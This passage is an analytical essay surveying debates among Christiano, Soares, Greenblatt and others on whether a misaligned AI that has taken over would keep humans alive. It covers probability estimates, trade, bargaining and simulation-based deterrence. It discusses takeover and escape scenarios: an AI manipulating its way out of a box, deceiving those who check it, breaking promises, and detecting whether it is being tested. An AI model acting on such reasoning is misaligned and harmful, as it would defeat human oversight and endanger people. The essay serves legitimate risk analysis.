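A toy example shows why the number of causes matters. Suppose each species' kindness is scored from 0 to 10. If a single accident decides the score, giving 10 or 0 with equal probability, half of all species have no kindness. If ten independent accidents each add one point or nothing with equal probability, only one species in 1,024 has no kindness, and about two-thirds score 4, 5 or 6. But if kindness requires all ten accidents, only one species in 1,024 has any.

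So a lot depends on whether the causes add up or work only in combination. Christiano says they look additive, and he is probably right about most of them. Empathy can make people kinder whether or not they are religious. But the example assumes that each accident is fairly likely, which a list of things that happened to humans can't show.

The argument is also weaker for machines than for aliens, because an AI never lived in a tribe. Christiano answers that other accidents could make AIs kind. Developers train them to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and place them among people who expect them to seem kind and reward them for it. Yudkowsky's usual reply is that such training gives you "ice cream and condoms". Evolution selected our ancestors for finding nourishing food and having children, and in new surroundings their descendants eat ice cream and use contraception. An AI trained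 to please people might likewise end up wanting some odd substitute for pleasing them. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had just explained how humans kept their kindness in new surroundings after much weaker pressure to be kind. He could accept odds of 50 per cent, or somewhat lower, that AI would do the same, but said that putting them near zero "seems like a joke".

Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's points persuasive. Evolution shaped us mostly before we became intelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes intelligent. If kindness is a disadvantage in training, an intelligent AI is more likely to discover this, and further training will eventually remove the kindness. But Christiano thought that a very small amount of kindness is hardly ever a disadvantage. One reader of the exchange concluded that aliens were more likely to be kind than he had thought, but he still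 expected AI to act kindly without valuing kindness.

Kindness might also disappear when AIs build other AIs. A participant in a later discussion argued that AIs that use no resources on humans would gradually outnumber the others, so the smallest amounts of care would disappear first. He noted an exception for patient AIs, which could compete as hard as possible now and act on their other values once they were safe. An AI with a slight love of music could wait a million years to act on it, but one with a slight love of humans would have to store them somehow, because otherwise they would be dead by then.

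### Parks, cows, horses and pets

People set aside land for other species, so perhaps an AI would do the same for us. The amount of land they protect supports Christiano's argument. A millionth of the Earth's land is about 150 square kilometres, and Yellowstone National Park alone covers 60 times that. But people gave up less than the area suggests, because governments often protect mountains and ice that few people wanted to farm.

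Humans treat animals far worse outside the parks. Farm animals now outweigh wild mammals many times over, and Masterson writes in *What success looks like for animals* that humans kill billions of animals every day. As another writer in the later discussion pointed out, people spend far more on things that harm animals than on animals' welfare. But people get a lot of meat from those animals, while a superintelligence would get almost nothing extra from killing us. A stronger counterexample to Christiano's argument would be a species that people allowed to die out when saving it would have taken very little.

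In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. Humanity may have given the frog more than a trillionth of its concern, but nobody turned that concern into a plan in time. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt lists this as one way that slight care could fail. He observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities, even when they would take few resources, because each one takes some effort to organise. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better.

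Conservationists also mostly try to protect species and landscapes rather than individual animals. They can be delighted with a herd of five hundred where there were once a million. An AI with the same attitude to humans might preserve our species by keeping a healthy breeding population of a few thousand, and let the rest of us die.

People manage reserves according to their own tastes. In the 1920s, government hunters killed the last wolf packs in Yellowstone, and in 1995 officials brought wolves back. Yudkowsky and Soares mention malarial mosquitoes, which kill half a million children a year, and screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals from the inside. Few people would leave these species unchanged if they could make the larvae less painful or have them eat plants. An AI might likewise want to change something in us, and breed humans without music or without loneliness.

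Love of nature may not last into a richer future either. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks why the people in one forecast, who live among robot factories and huge strip mines, would also achieve an extreme conservation success. It calls for an answer before anyone makes an irreversible mistake.

Soares says one of the main reasons we haven't replaced cows is that we can't yet turn the same matter into something that serves us better. If laboratories learn to grow cheap meat, he expects there may be far fewer cows. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived. According to the supplement *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, some remained useful, and people who loved horses kept others. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans would also have to be either useful or loved to be kept. They rule out usefulness because an AI could rearrange our matter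 into something that does any job better.

Some people liked horses, so horses didn't die out when they stopped being useful. Christiano can accept everything the supplement says about horses, since he expects an AI to be fond of us in the same way, though only very slightly. Another page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, argues that an AI would keep us only if we were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences, and that for almost any preference we aren't. But the preference Christiano has in mind is for existing people to get what they want, and by definition an AI can't satisfy that with anybody else.

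The computer pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we are lucky, machines might decide to keep us as pets. Matt Jones takes the idea seriously in his lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (2026). His two dogs have good food, healthcare and no chores, but their ancestors were wolves that hunted and took risks. He says some wolves came close to the campfire for warmth and scraps, and over generations they exchanged freedom for security without being forced.

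There are far more dogs than wolves today, so the wolves that began living with people did very well in numbers. But their descendants are also what Soares means by a warped species. People were fond of them and fed them, but bred some of them into animals that can hardly breathe. If a superintelligence that cared slightly about us treated us as we have treated dogs, it wouldn't kill us, as Christiano argues, but we might not want what it did instead, as Soares argues.

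### How likely are people to survive a takeover?

Christiano's 50 per cent covers several ways people might die, and he thinks three of them are each more likely than an AI that doesn't care about us at all killing us incidentally for resources. People might die because AIs were fighting one another, or because a weak AI had to kill or threaten people to win. An AI might also have some other preference that conflicted with our survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

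Soares says that his essay on why an AI would kill us was only about a completely indifferent AI. Shortly before the book came out, he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us at all, we tend to die as a side effect. Greenblatt accepts this. He expects everyone to die if the AIs have all the power and nobody inside or outside gives them a reason to keep people alive. He and Soares disagree about how often the AIs would have such a reason.

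Greenblatt's estimate has several parts. All of them assume that AIs whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions have already taken over.

| Outcome after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| The AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| A slight motive, if the AIs have one, isn't enough | 20% |
| Industrial growth kills a large fraction of people | 25% |
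| Industrial growth kills everyone | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to harm people kill everyone | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industrial growth doesn't | 5% |
| Humanity dies out for any of these reasons | about 25% |

Greenblatt multiplies 85 per cent by the 80 per cent chance that a slight motive is enough, and rounds the result from 68 per cent to 70. He then makes two small corrections. The first is for the perhaps 30 per cent chance that the AIs care enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive, which lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent. The second is for the possibility that the AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all.

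Greenblatt expects that even if humanity survives, about 35 per cent of people will die, many of them in the takeover. Together with the 25 per cent chance of extinction, this means he expects about half of the people now alive to die. He counts scanning someone's brain against their will, or rewiring it so that they approve of the AI, as killing them. This deals with part of Soares's worry, because Greenblatt's definition also counts a humanity warped beyond recognition as dead.

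The 85 per cent includes both cases in which the AI spares people out of kindness and cases in which someone else gives it something in return for keeping them alive. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the figure comes from the second group. He also doesn't explain in any detail why, in about 10 per cent of cases, industrial growth would kill a large fraction of people but not everyone.

A commenter on the notes shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions but would lower the 85 per cent estimate to no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Only 1 per cent of probability comes from the AI itself caring about us, and most of the rest comes from trade with aliens. He argues that the question arises only after a takeover, when the developers must already have failed badly. If they had been skilful enough to make an AI care about actual people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. A failed attempt would be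 much more likely to produce an AI that runs crude simulations of humans who constantly praise its work.

This is a good reason to put the chance of care lower after a takeover than before one, but 1 per cent seems too low. That figure is based on the assumption that only skilful engineers could produce care for people. Christiano's main example is evolution, which produced some kindness in humans without anybody aiming for it.

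With the commenter's 15 per cent, Greenblatt's calculation gives only a 12 per cent chance that a motive exists and is enough. In Greenblatt's figures, when there is no adequate motive, industrial growth kills everyone roughly half the time. If the same proportion held here, it would kill everyone more than 40 per cent of the time. Almost all of the disagreement therefore comes from the first row of the table, which has the least evidence behind it.

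In a comment under Soares's essay, Greenblatt first put the chance that the AI kills literally everyone at about a third, but he later thought extinction notably less likely than that. Soares argued that most forms of caring would end with people dead, though he wasn't sure he would go above 90 per cent. He also didn't confidently rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of its own.

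Soares hadn't thought much about these outcomes because he considers them all nearly as bad as extinction. He wants the universe as a whole to become wonderful. Carl Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If death isn't nearly certain, he said, telling people it is would be wrong in the same way as a climate activist claiming that one missed target will soon kill everybody. Soares answered that he expects people to die in the ordinary sense, and that many people would find on reflection that they care about more than their own families. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the number of deaths shouldn't change what anyone does, but he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

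The commenter who doubts the 85 per cent also gives a numerical example that shows how little slight care might get us. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills. It gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes, but only 10 for each star it lets humans use. Killing all eight billion people would lose the AI as many points as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system to keep us alive.

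Even this agent might kill everyone. At the rate Ord calculates, at least 8 million stars move out of reach about every 20 minutes, so the AI would spare people only if doing so delayed it by less than about 20 minutes. To wait a month, it would have to value each person at two stars or more. If it did spare us, it would give us only the stars needed to keep us alive, because it values a star a hundred times more when it controls the star itself than when we do.

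## Could trade, rivals or uncertainty give it a reason to leave a reserve?

A paperclip maximiser with no concern for anybody would still leave people a planet if it expected to get more paperclips that way. People might have something to trade, or other powerful agents might offer it something in return for leaving the planet alone. It might also leave the planet alone because it isn't sure who is watching.

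### Trading with a better producer

People who expect a superintelligence to trade with us often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous. It states that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50.

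Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country gets what it wanted, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. Both gain because making a hot dog takes as long as making 2.25 buns in Freedonia and 1.5 in Sylvania. At two buns per hot dog, Freedonia saves time by buying hot dogs and Sylvania saves time by selling them.

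So people could be worse than a superintelligence at everything and still be worth trading with. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land. The trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, in which it could make fewer than two hot dogs. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields and use them to make a thousand hot dogs, it would gain far more than by trading, unless the seizure took a great deal of work.

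Yudkowsky points out that Europeans didn't always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more to Europeans than the inhabitants' labour. He also extends his comparison with Arnault's $77 by likening buying sunlight from a superintelligence to selling Arnault an Oreo for that price. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and have no cheaper way of getting one. Likewise, people would have to use their sunlight to make something that the agent valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight, which would be surprising if the agent were better than us at making everything.

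### Ants and bandits

A common reply to hopes of trade is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that people who say this are wrong about the reason. Ants could do many jobs that we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks in walls and chasing pests off crops, and we can't force them to do this work. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 of sugar a day and could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

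We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, but an AI could tell us both. Even creatures with no useful skills can trade by agreeing to stay away, as ants could if they understood that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything we can do, but she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful.

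She is probably right about that period, when an AI might have good plans but too few robots to carry them out. Her argument is weaker once it has enough robots. Ants take up very little that we want, but we would dig up a nest that sat on a gold seam, even if we could talk to the ants. A paperclip maximiser can use everything we live on, so although it might warn us to move, it would also want anywhere we could go.

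A related argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of bandits. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, but one who settles down does better by taking only part, because people who can keep some of their crop will plant another. Suppose villagers grow 100 sacks of grain a year. If the bandit takes it all, they starve and he gets only those 100 sacks, whereas taking 40 a year gives him 400 over ten years. A patient paperclip maximiser that needed human workers would have the same reason to tax people lightly and keep them healthy.

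But if the bandit had machines that could grow 1,000 sacks a year in the same fields, he would want the fields without the villagers. Under this argument, people are safe only as long as they are the best available use of the land they live on.

### A settlement while people are still strong

People might get better terms by threatening to fight than by offering to work. Fighting destroys things, so both sides can do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division a war would produce.

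Say there are 100 units of resources to divide, and a war would destroy 10 of them. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of winning the other 90, it can expect 81 from fighting and people can expect 9. Any agreement that gives the agent more than 81 and people more than 9, such as a split of 86 and 14, is better for both.

In such a deal, people can get at most what they expect from fighting plus whatever a war would waste. That could be a lot while the agent depends on power stations and factories that people could wreck. Once the agent is almost certain to win and would lose only a thousandth of a unit in the war, it has no reason to leave people more than about that much. People would need much more at first. Even if all eight billion lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would fill about 4 per cent of the Earth's land, without counting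 most of the farms that fed them.

An early agreement also has to last. The agent might accept 86 units this year, but if it could easily take all 100 next year, it would do better to break its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't expect an AI to have anything like a human sense of honour, and once it is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it. If people foresee this, they might refuse the early bargain and fight while they still have a chance.

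In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that AIs that care mainly about the near future are more likely to accept deals from humans and gain less from taking over. Such an AI might prefer a modest offer now if most of what it wants would lose its value before a takeover finished. A paperclip maximiser that values paperclips equally at every time until the end of the universe doesn't have this reason to accept a deal.

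### The agent in a box

People would have the most bargaining power before they released the agent. Suppose they have built a paperclip maximiser and locked it in a secure computer. It will make no paperclips unless they let it out, so they offer to release it if it leaves them half the universe. Half is much better for the agent than nothing, so it seems the agent should accept and keep its word.

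Nate Soares examined this offer in his 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He expects that an actual superintelligence would manipulate its way out. Even if it couldn't, he thinks the deal would fail because people can't tell whether the agent will keep its promise. They might study its design, decide there is a 50 per cent chance that it is honest, and conclude that an expected quarter of the universe is better than waiting for a rival company to release something worse. The same reasoning would lead them to release an agent that meant to cheat them. When it came time to keep the promise, the agent would see that being honest had made no difference to its release, so it would keep everything.

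Some people hope that advanced agents would cooperate anyway because they would follow a more sophisticated decision theory than ours. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. On some decision theories, an agent facing an exact copy of itself should cooperate, because its copy will make the same choice. Soares accepts this but replies that such an agent would still betray a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate no matter what the agent does. People who release an agent without knowing whether it will cooperate are like the rock, because their choice doesn't depend on the agent's.

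So the deal works only if people can distinguish an agent that will keep its promise from one that is pretending. Soares suspects that anyone who understood artificial minds that well could build a kind one and wouldn't need the deal. That may be too strong, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But the agent would have a strong reason to deceive the people checking it, and they would also have to make sure that it understood "half the universe for human purposes" the same way they did.

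### Buyers from elsewhere

If the agent expands through space for long enough, it may meet alien civilisations, and it might spare people in case some of those civilisations would pay for them. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he finds it plausible that an AI would record the state of our brains in order to sell us later. Another participant asks why aliens should be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, and suggests that there may be many kinds of alien, so some might care about us even if the average one doesn't.

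By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, storing the data for everybody alive would take only as much matter as 130 one-gram paperclips. If scanning people and guarding the data took a million times as much, the total would be 130 tonnes. An agent that saw only a one in a million chance of ever finding a buyer would still scan and store people if the buyer was likely to give more than 130 million tonnes of paperclips in return. A civilisation with its own galaxy could easily supply that much, which is about a tenth of the mass of a rocky asteroid a kilometre across.

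People would still have died in the meantime, unless being scanned and stored counts as surviving. Their future would depend on what the buyers wanted them for. Soares says we wouldn't be trading with the AI. We would have lost everything we could have had and then relied on the kindness of strangers.

Aliens who valued uninterrupted lives might offer more for people who had never died, which would give the agent a reason to keep us in a shelter or leave us the Earth. But they would have to want us in particular. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes who doubts that AI would care about us puts the chance that dealings with aliens would motivate it to keep us at 5 to 10 per cent. He thinks the aliens would have to be so sad about losing humans that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. That is a lot to require, although many people feel something similar about whales.

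### Perhaps it is only a test

An agent that has apparently conquered the Earth can't be certain that the Earth is real. Its developers might be testing it in a simulated world to see what it does when it thinks it has won, and they would switch it off if it killed everyone. So it might behave well just in case.

Soares expects the agent to find out quickly whether it is in a simulation, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation its makers could run. The agent could set problems that need enormous computation, such as factoring huge numbers, and check the answers. It could also make clever trades on the stock market and see whether prices moved as they would if millions of human brains were reacting.

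An AI would find it harder to detect a deception by a civilisation much richer than ours. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends this version against Soares, and traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses the idea briefly as "anthropic capture".

1. In some possible futures, people succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, and they gain galaxies of resources.
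2. They use a little of this to simulate AIs that have just taken over an Earth like ours and believe they are in the real world.
3. Whenever a simulated AI spares its simulated humans, they reward it by making real examples of whatever it values.
4. A paperclip maximiser on the real Earth knows that someone might do this and can't rule out that it is in one of the simulations.

Suppose it cares only about real paperclips. Let *p* be its probability that it is in such a simulation, *R* the reward for sparing people and *c* what it would lose by sparing them if the Earth is real. It should spare them if

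*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *c* is a billionth of the paperclips the agent could ever make and *R* is a millionth, the agent should spare people as long as *p* is above about one in a thousand. But if people want half the universe, *c* is a half, and if *p* is one in a thousand they would have to offer the agent about 500 universes full of paperclips. Such an offer can therefore give the agent a reason to leave a small reserve, but never a large share. Soares's example is about a large share: he imagines people who ask for half of everything and offer to return 1 per cent, which the agent predictably refuses.

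His better objection is that simulators might reward an AI for anything, including making paperclips efficiently or filling the universe with corkscrews. If rewards for killing people were as likely as rewards for sparing them, the two would cancel out and the agent could ignore both. But rewards for sparing people seem more likely. Paul Christiano argues that humans care about their own survival and would give far more than a billionth of a universe to secure it. Other species that built dangerous machines would probably feel the same, and it is hard to think of anyone with a comparable motive to reward a machine for killing its makers.

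The ability to see through simulations also matters less here, because the agent would have to decide what to do with the Earth long before it had a galaxy of computers with which to test its surroundings thoroughly. But it could scan everyone and postpone the question, so its doubts about whether it was in a simulation might lead it to store us as data instead of leaving us alive on Earth.

Soares is more persuasive about punishments. If people promise to make simulated AIs suffer unless they behave, they are making a threat, and an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. He expects a superintelligence to have a policy of ignoring such promises. An offer of real paperclips isn't a threat, because receiving it leaves nobody worse off.

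### Trading with somebody it can never meet

Two agents might even cooperate without any contact. Suppose one of them, the Friend, lives beyond the reachable universe and cares about the people on Earth. It can't send help to us or a message to our paperclip maximiser, but both it and the maximiser can work out roughly what sorts of agents exist elsewhere and how they reason.

The Friend decides to make some paperclips in its own region if agents like the maximiser would spare their creators in return. The maximiser works out that the Friend has probably decided this. If sparing people means the maximiser makes a billionth fewer paperclips, and the Friend would make two billionths as many in exchange, the total goes up and the Friend gets something it couldn't get anywhere else. This is called acausal trade because neither agent's action causes the other's, and each acts on a prediction of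 what the other would do.

A looser version, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't need such detailed predictions. A voter might reason that if she stays at home, people who think like her probably will too. Similarly, an agent might treat its own decision to help others as evidence that similar agents across a very large universe are deciding to help it. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about whatever matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has tried to examine it.

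Both versions work only if the paperclip maximiser counts every paperclip in existence, including ones it will never see, and is willing to act on far-fetched possibilities. The Friend can't offer anything to a maximiser that counts only the paperclips it made itself.

Soares doubts that the Friend would want to make such a trade, because it would have to fill part of its own region with paperclips instead of happy people. If it wants more flourishing lives, creating them at home takes fewer resources. He adds that distant agents could use their spare resources for countless other things, such as giant gold obelisks, and asks why they should choose us. This is a good reason not to expect the Friend to trade for half the universe on our behalf. It is a weaker reason to think that nobody would trade to save the people already here, because creating other people somewhere else wouldn't save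 them.

Other humans are the most likely to care about us in particular. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world continually splits into branches, and in some branches people may build an AI that shares their values. They could trade with paperclip maximisers in the branches where this failed, giving up some of their own resources in return for the maximisers sparing people there. How much they could get depends on how common the successful branches are. If those branches have a millionth of the weight of the others, people in them would have to give up a thousandth of their resources to compensate the maximisers for a billionth of theirs.

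A 20 per cent chance of success doesn't imply that we succeed in 20 per cent of branches. We may be uncertain only because we don't know an outcome that is already settled, in which case it would be the same in nearly every branch. If success needed 75 extra coin tosses to come up heads, the successful branches would have about 3 × 10⁻²³ of the weight of the rest. People in them couldn't secure even one star for the other branches by giving up all 10²² stars within reach. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks that if we die, it will be for reasons that would have killed us in most branches, and gives rescue by this route only a 1 per cent chance.

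Greenblatt is more optimistic that outside agents, taken together, would offer a maximiser enough in exchange for keeping people alive. He allows that most agents may have better uses for their resources, but a tiny fraction of them could be enough if they spent a reasonable part of their resources on it. Nobody knows how many such agents exist or what they want. These arguments give a maximiser a possible reason to spend a very small amount of its resources keeping people alive, but it could reject them all without making a mistake.

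### Bostrom's cookies

A pure maximiser might ignore distant traders, but its designers could try to give it a reason to take them into account. Bostrom (2014) proposes this in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. In American football, a Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass at the end of a game. Bostrom's proposal is for people who don't know how to program good values into an AI and hope that somebody else's AI has them.

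The AI's builders give it an additional wish for something that it can't produce alone but that other superintelligences could provide using almost no resources. Bostrom calls such a wish porous because, like a sponge, it covers a lot of space but leaves most of it free for other uses. His example is a "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte file. The AI wants as many alien AIs as possible to make one, and lets them influence its behaviour in return.

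Let U₁ be the main goal, which the designers hoped would be human welfare but which turned out to be paperclips. Let U₂ be the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie. Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI maximises

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose that γ is 0.1, the AI can reach 10¹¹ galaxies and U₁ is proportional to the number it uses for paperclips. If one alien AI in a hundred makes a cookie, the bracket rises from 1 to 1.001, and the AI would give up about a hundred million galaxies for that.

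Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture only 1 per cent of this gain, that only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1 per cent of the influence within that group. People would still get about a hundred galaxies. (Bostrom's paper gives a thousand because it starts from a trade figure ten times what his formula implies.) A hundred galaxies would be far more than is needed to keep the present population alive, but only a billionth of the whole.

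The cookie must be something that alien superintelligences can guess how to make, but that civilisations like ours are unlikely to make by accident. If many AIs want cookies, each may wait for the others to give the aliens something in return for making them. Bostrom therefore suggests that a cookie should count only if an alien AI made it in order to trade with this particular AI. If the AI counted how many superintelligences had made a cookie, aliens could gain influence by creating copies of themselves, so he would have it count only those that arose independently.

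The scheme offers protection if programmers choose the wrong main goal but can still install the cookies. It doesn't help in Yudkowsky's version of the accident, in which nobody controls what the AI ends up wanting. Most of the influence the AI gives away also goes to aliens with no interest in us.

### Rivals in a hurry

So far we have assumed that the agent has all the time it wants. If it is racing a rival, it can lose a large part of the universe by delaying even a few days, which is why Christiano worries most about conflict between AIs. Soares doesn't expect long struggles of this kind, because he thinks a single AI would soon gain a decisive lead.

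The AIs could agree to slow down together, if each could check that the other was complying. Each would then keep its share of the universe and lose almost nothing by waiting. But if both care only about paperclips and staples, neither gains anything from a joint delay, so neither has a reason to propose one. At least one of them would need to want to spare people, or expect a reward for doing so. It could then offer the other something small in return for waiting. If the rivals couldn't make agreements, a weak motive to spare people would have no effect.

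### Colonists who keep nothing back

A race could continue long after the Earth's fate was settled. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the colonists at the front of an expanding wave would be those that use all their resources to spread, because competition selects for them.

Imagine two kinds of probe that travel from star to star. At each stop, one kind uses all the material to build new probes, and the other keeps back a tenth for something it values. So for every ten probes that the first kind sends out, the second sends nine. After 100 stops, there is only one of the second kind for every 38,000 of the first. A colonist that stops to make paperclips would disappear from the front of the wave of colonisation just as surely as one that stops to plant a forest, leaving agents that seem to want nothing except to spread.

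That would be bad for every other value, including paperclips. But Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that colonists can keep their values while giving up very little. A patient colonist who loves forests can behave like the pure spreader until there are no more stars to claim, then plant the forests. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a colony that used its first thousand years of starlight to make new probes would use only a ten-millionth of the total.

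Shulman's reply seems right as long as colonists can hold on to what they claim. If a neighbour can attack at any time, no colonist ever reaches a stage at which it can safely stop putting resources into weapons. The reply also doesn't help people alive today, who can't wait that long.

Competition of this sort favours neither kind agents nor paperclip maximisers. If each keeps its values until the race is over, they end up dividing the universe roughly according to their starting positions.

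### Dividing the universe

Agents that are about equally strong have good reason to agree on such a division instead of fighting for it. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to find a fair bargain. Let *a* and *b* be what the two sides would get without an agreement. They should choose the amounts *x* and *y* that make

(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*)

as large as possible. If there are 100 units to divide and each side expects 40 from a war, the answer is 50 each. If one side expects 70 and the other 10, the answer is 80 and 20. A side that can expect almost nothing from fighting, and can't do much damage, gets almost nothing from the bargain either.

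Besides avoiding a war, two agents can gain by dividing resources according to what each values most. Suppose a universe contains 100 units of iron and 100 of starlight. One agent makes paperclips and gets 3 points from each unit of iron and 1 from each unit of starlight. The other runs computers and gets 1 point from each unit of iron and 3 from each unit of starlight. If each takes half of everything, each gets 200 points. If the first takes all the iron and the second takes all the starlight, each gets 300. Two agents can also both gain if one is impatient and the other is happy to wait, or if one wants a particular planet and the other doesn't mind which planets it has.

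One object can sometimes serve two goals. Bostrom imagines people who think a good universe is full of duck-like things, but aren't sure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. An AI that valued both could make things that walk and quack like ducks, and lose very little by either standard. A paperclip maximiser that cared only about shape might let someone else run a computer inside its paperclips.

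Bargains like these could leave other values with much more than a reserve. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs divide the reachable universe and one of them shares human values. On Ord's figures, that AI would get about two billion galaxies, and it could secure the Earth's safety by offering the others very little in return. But other values gain this way only if some party to the bargain already holds them and has power. In 2025, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse described compromise between values as a way the future could go well even if people never agree about what is good. They too treat threats as a serious danger to such compromise.

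### What threats do to a bargain

Under Nash's formula, one side can get a better deal by worsening what the other side would get without one. Suppose one agent wants paperclips and the other cares about people. Without threats, each expects 40 from a war, and they settle on 50 each. The paperclip agent then threatens to create a huge number of suffering minds if there is no deal, which would be as bad for the other agent as losing 100 units. If carrying out the threat would use almost none of the paperclip agent's resources, that agent still expects 40 without a deal, but the other now expects −60. The formula then gives the paperclip agent everything.

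The agent that cares about people can't easily make an equally severe threat in return. The worst outcome for a paperclip maximiser is that there are no paperclips, but there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for an agent that minds suffering.

Soares answers that sensible agents refuse to give in to threats, so that nobody gains by threatening them. If everyone could prove that they would never give in, threats might disappear. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns against assuming that very clever agents will always avoid destructive conflict. After a war, both sides can usually see a settlement that would have been better for both, but neither necessarily made a mistake beforehand, when it didn't know how far the other would go. An agent that expects most of its targets to give in may do best by committing to carry out its threats,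 and it will then sometimes meet a target that has committed never to give in.

If outsiders would trade with an AI to keep us alive, they might also give it something to stop hurting us. An AI that would otherwise be indifferent to us could then have a reason to hurt us. Greenblatt mentions the possibility that an AI would harm people as a threat against somebody who cares about them, and thinks the result would probably be worse than death.
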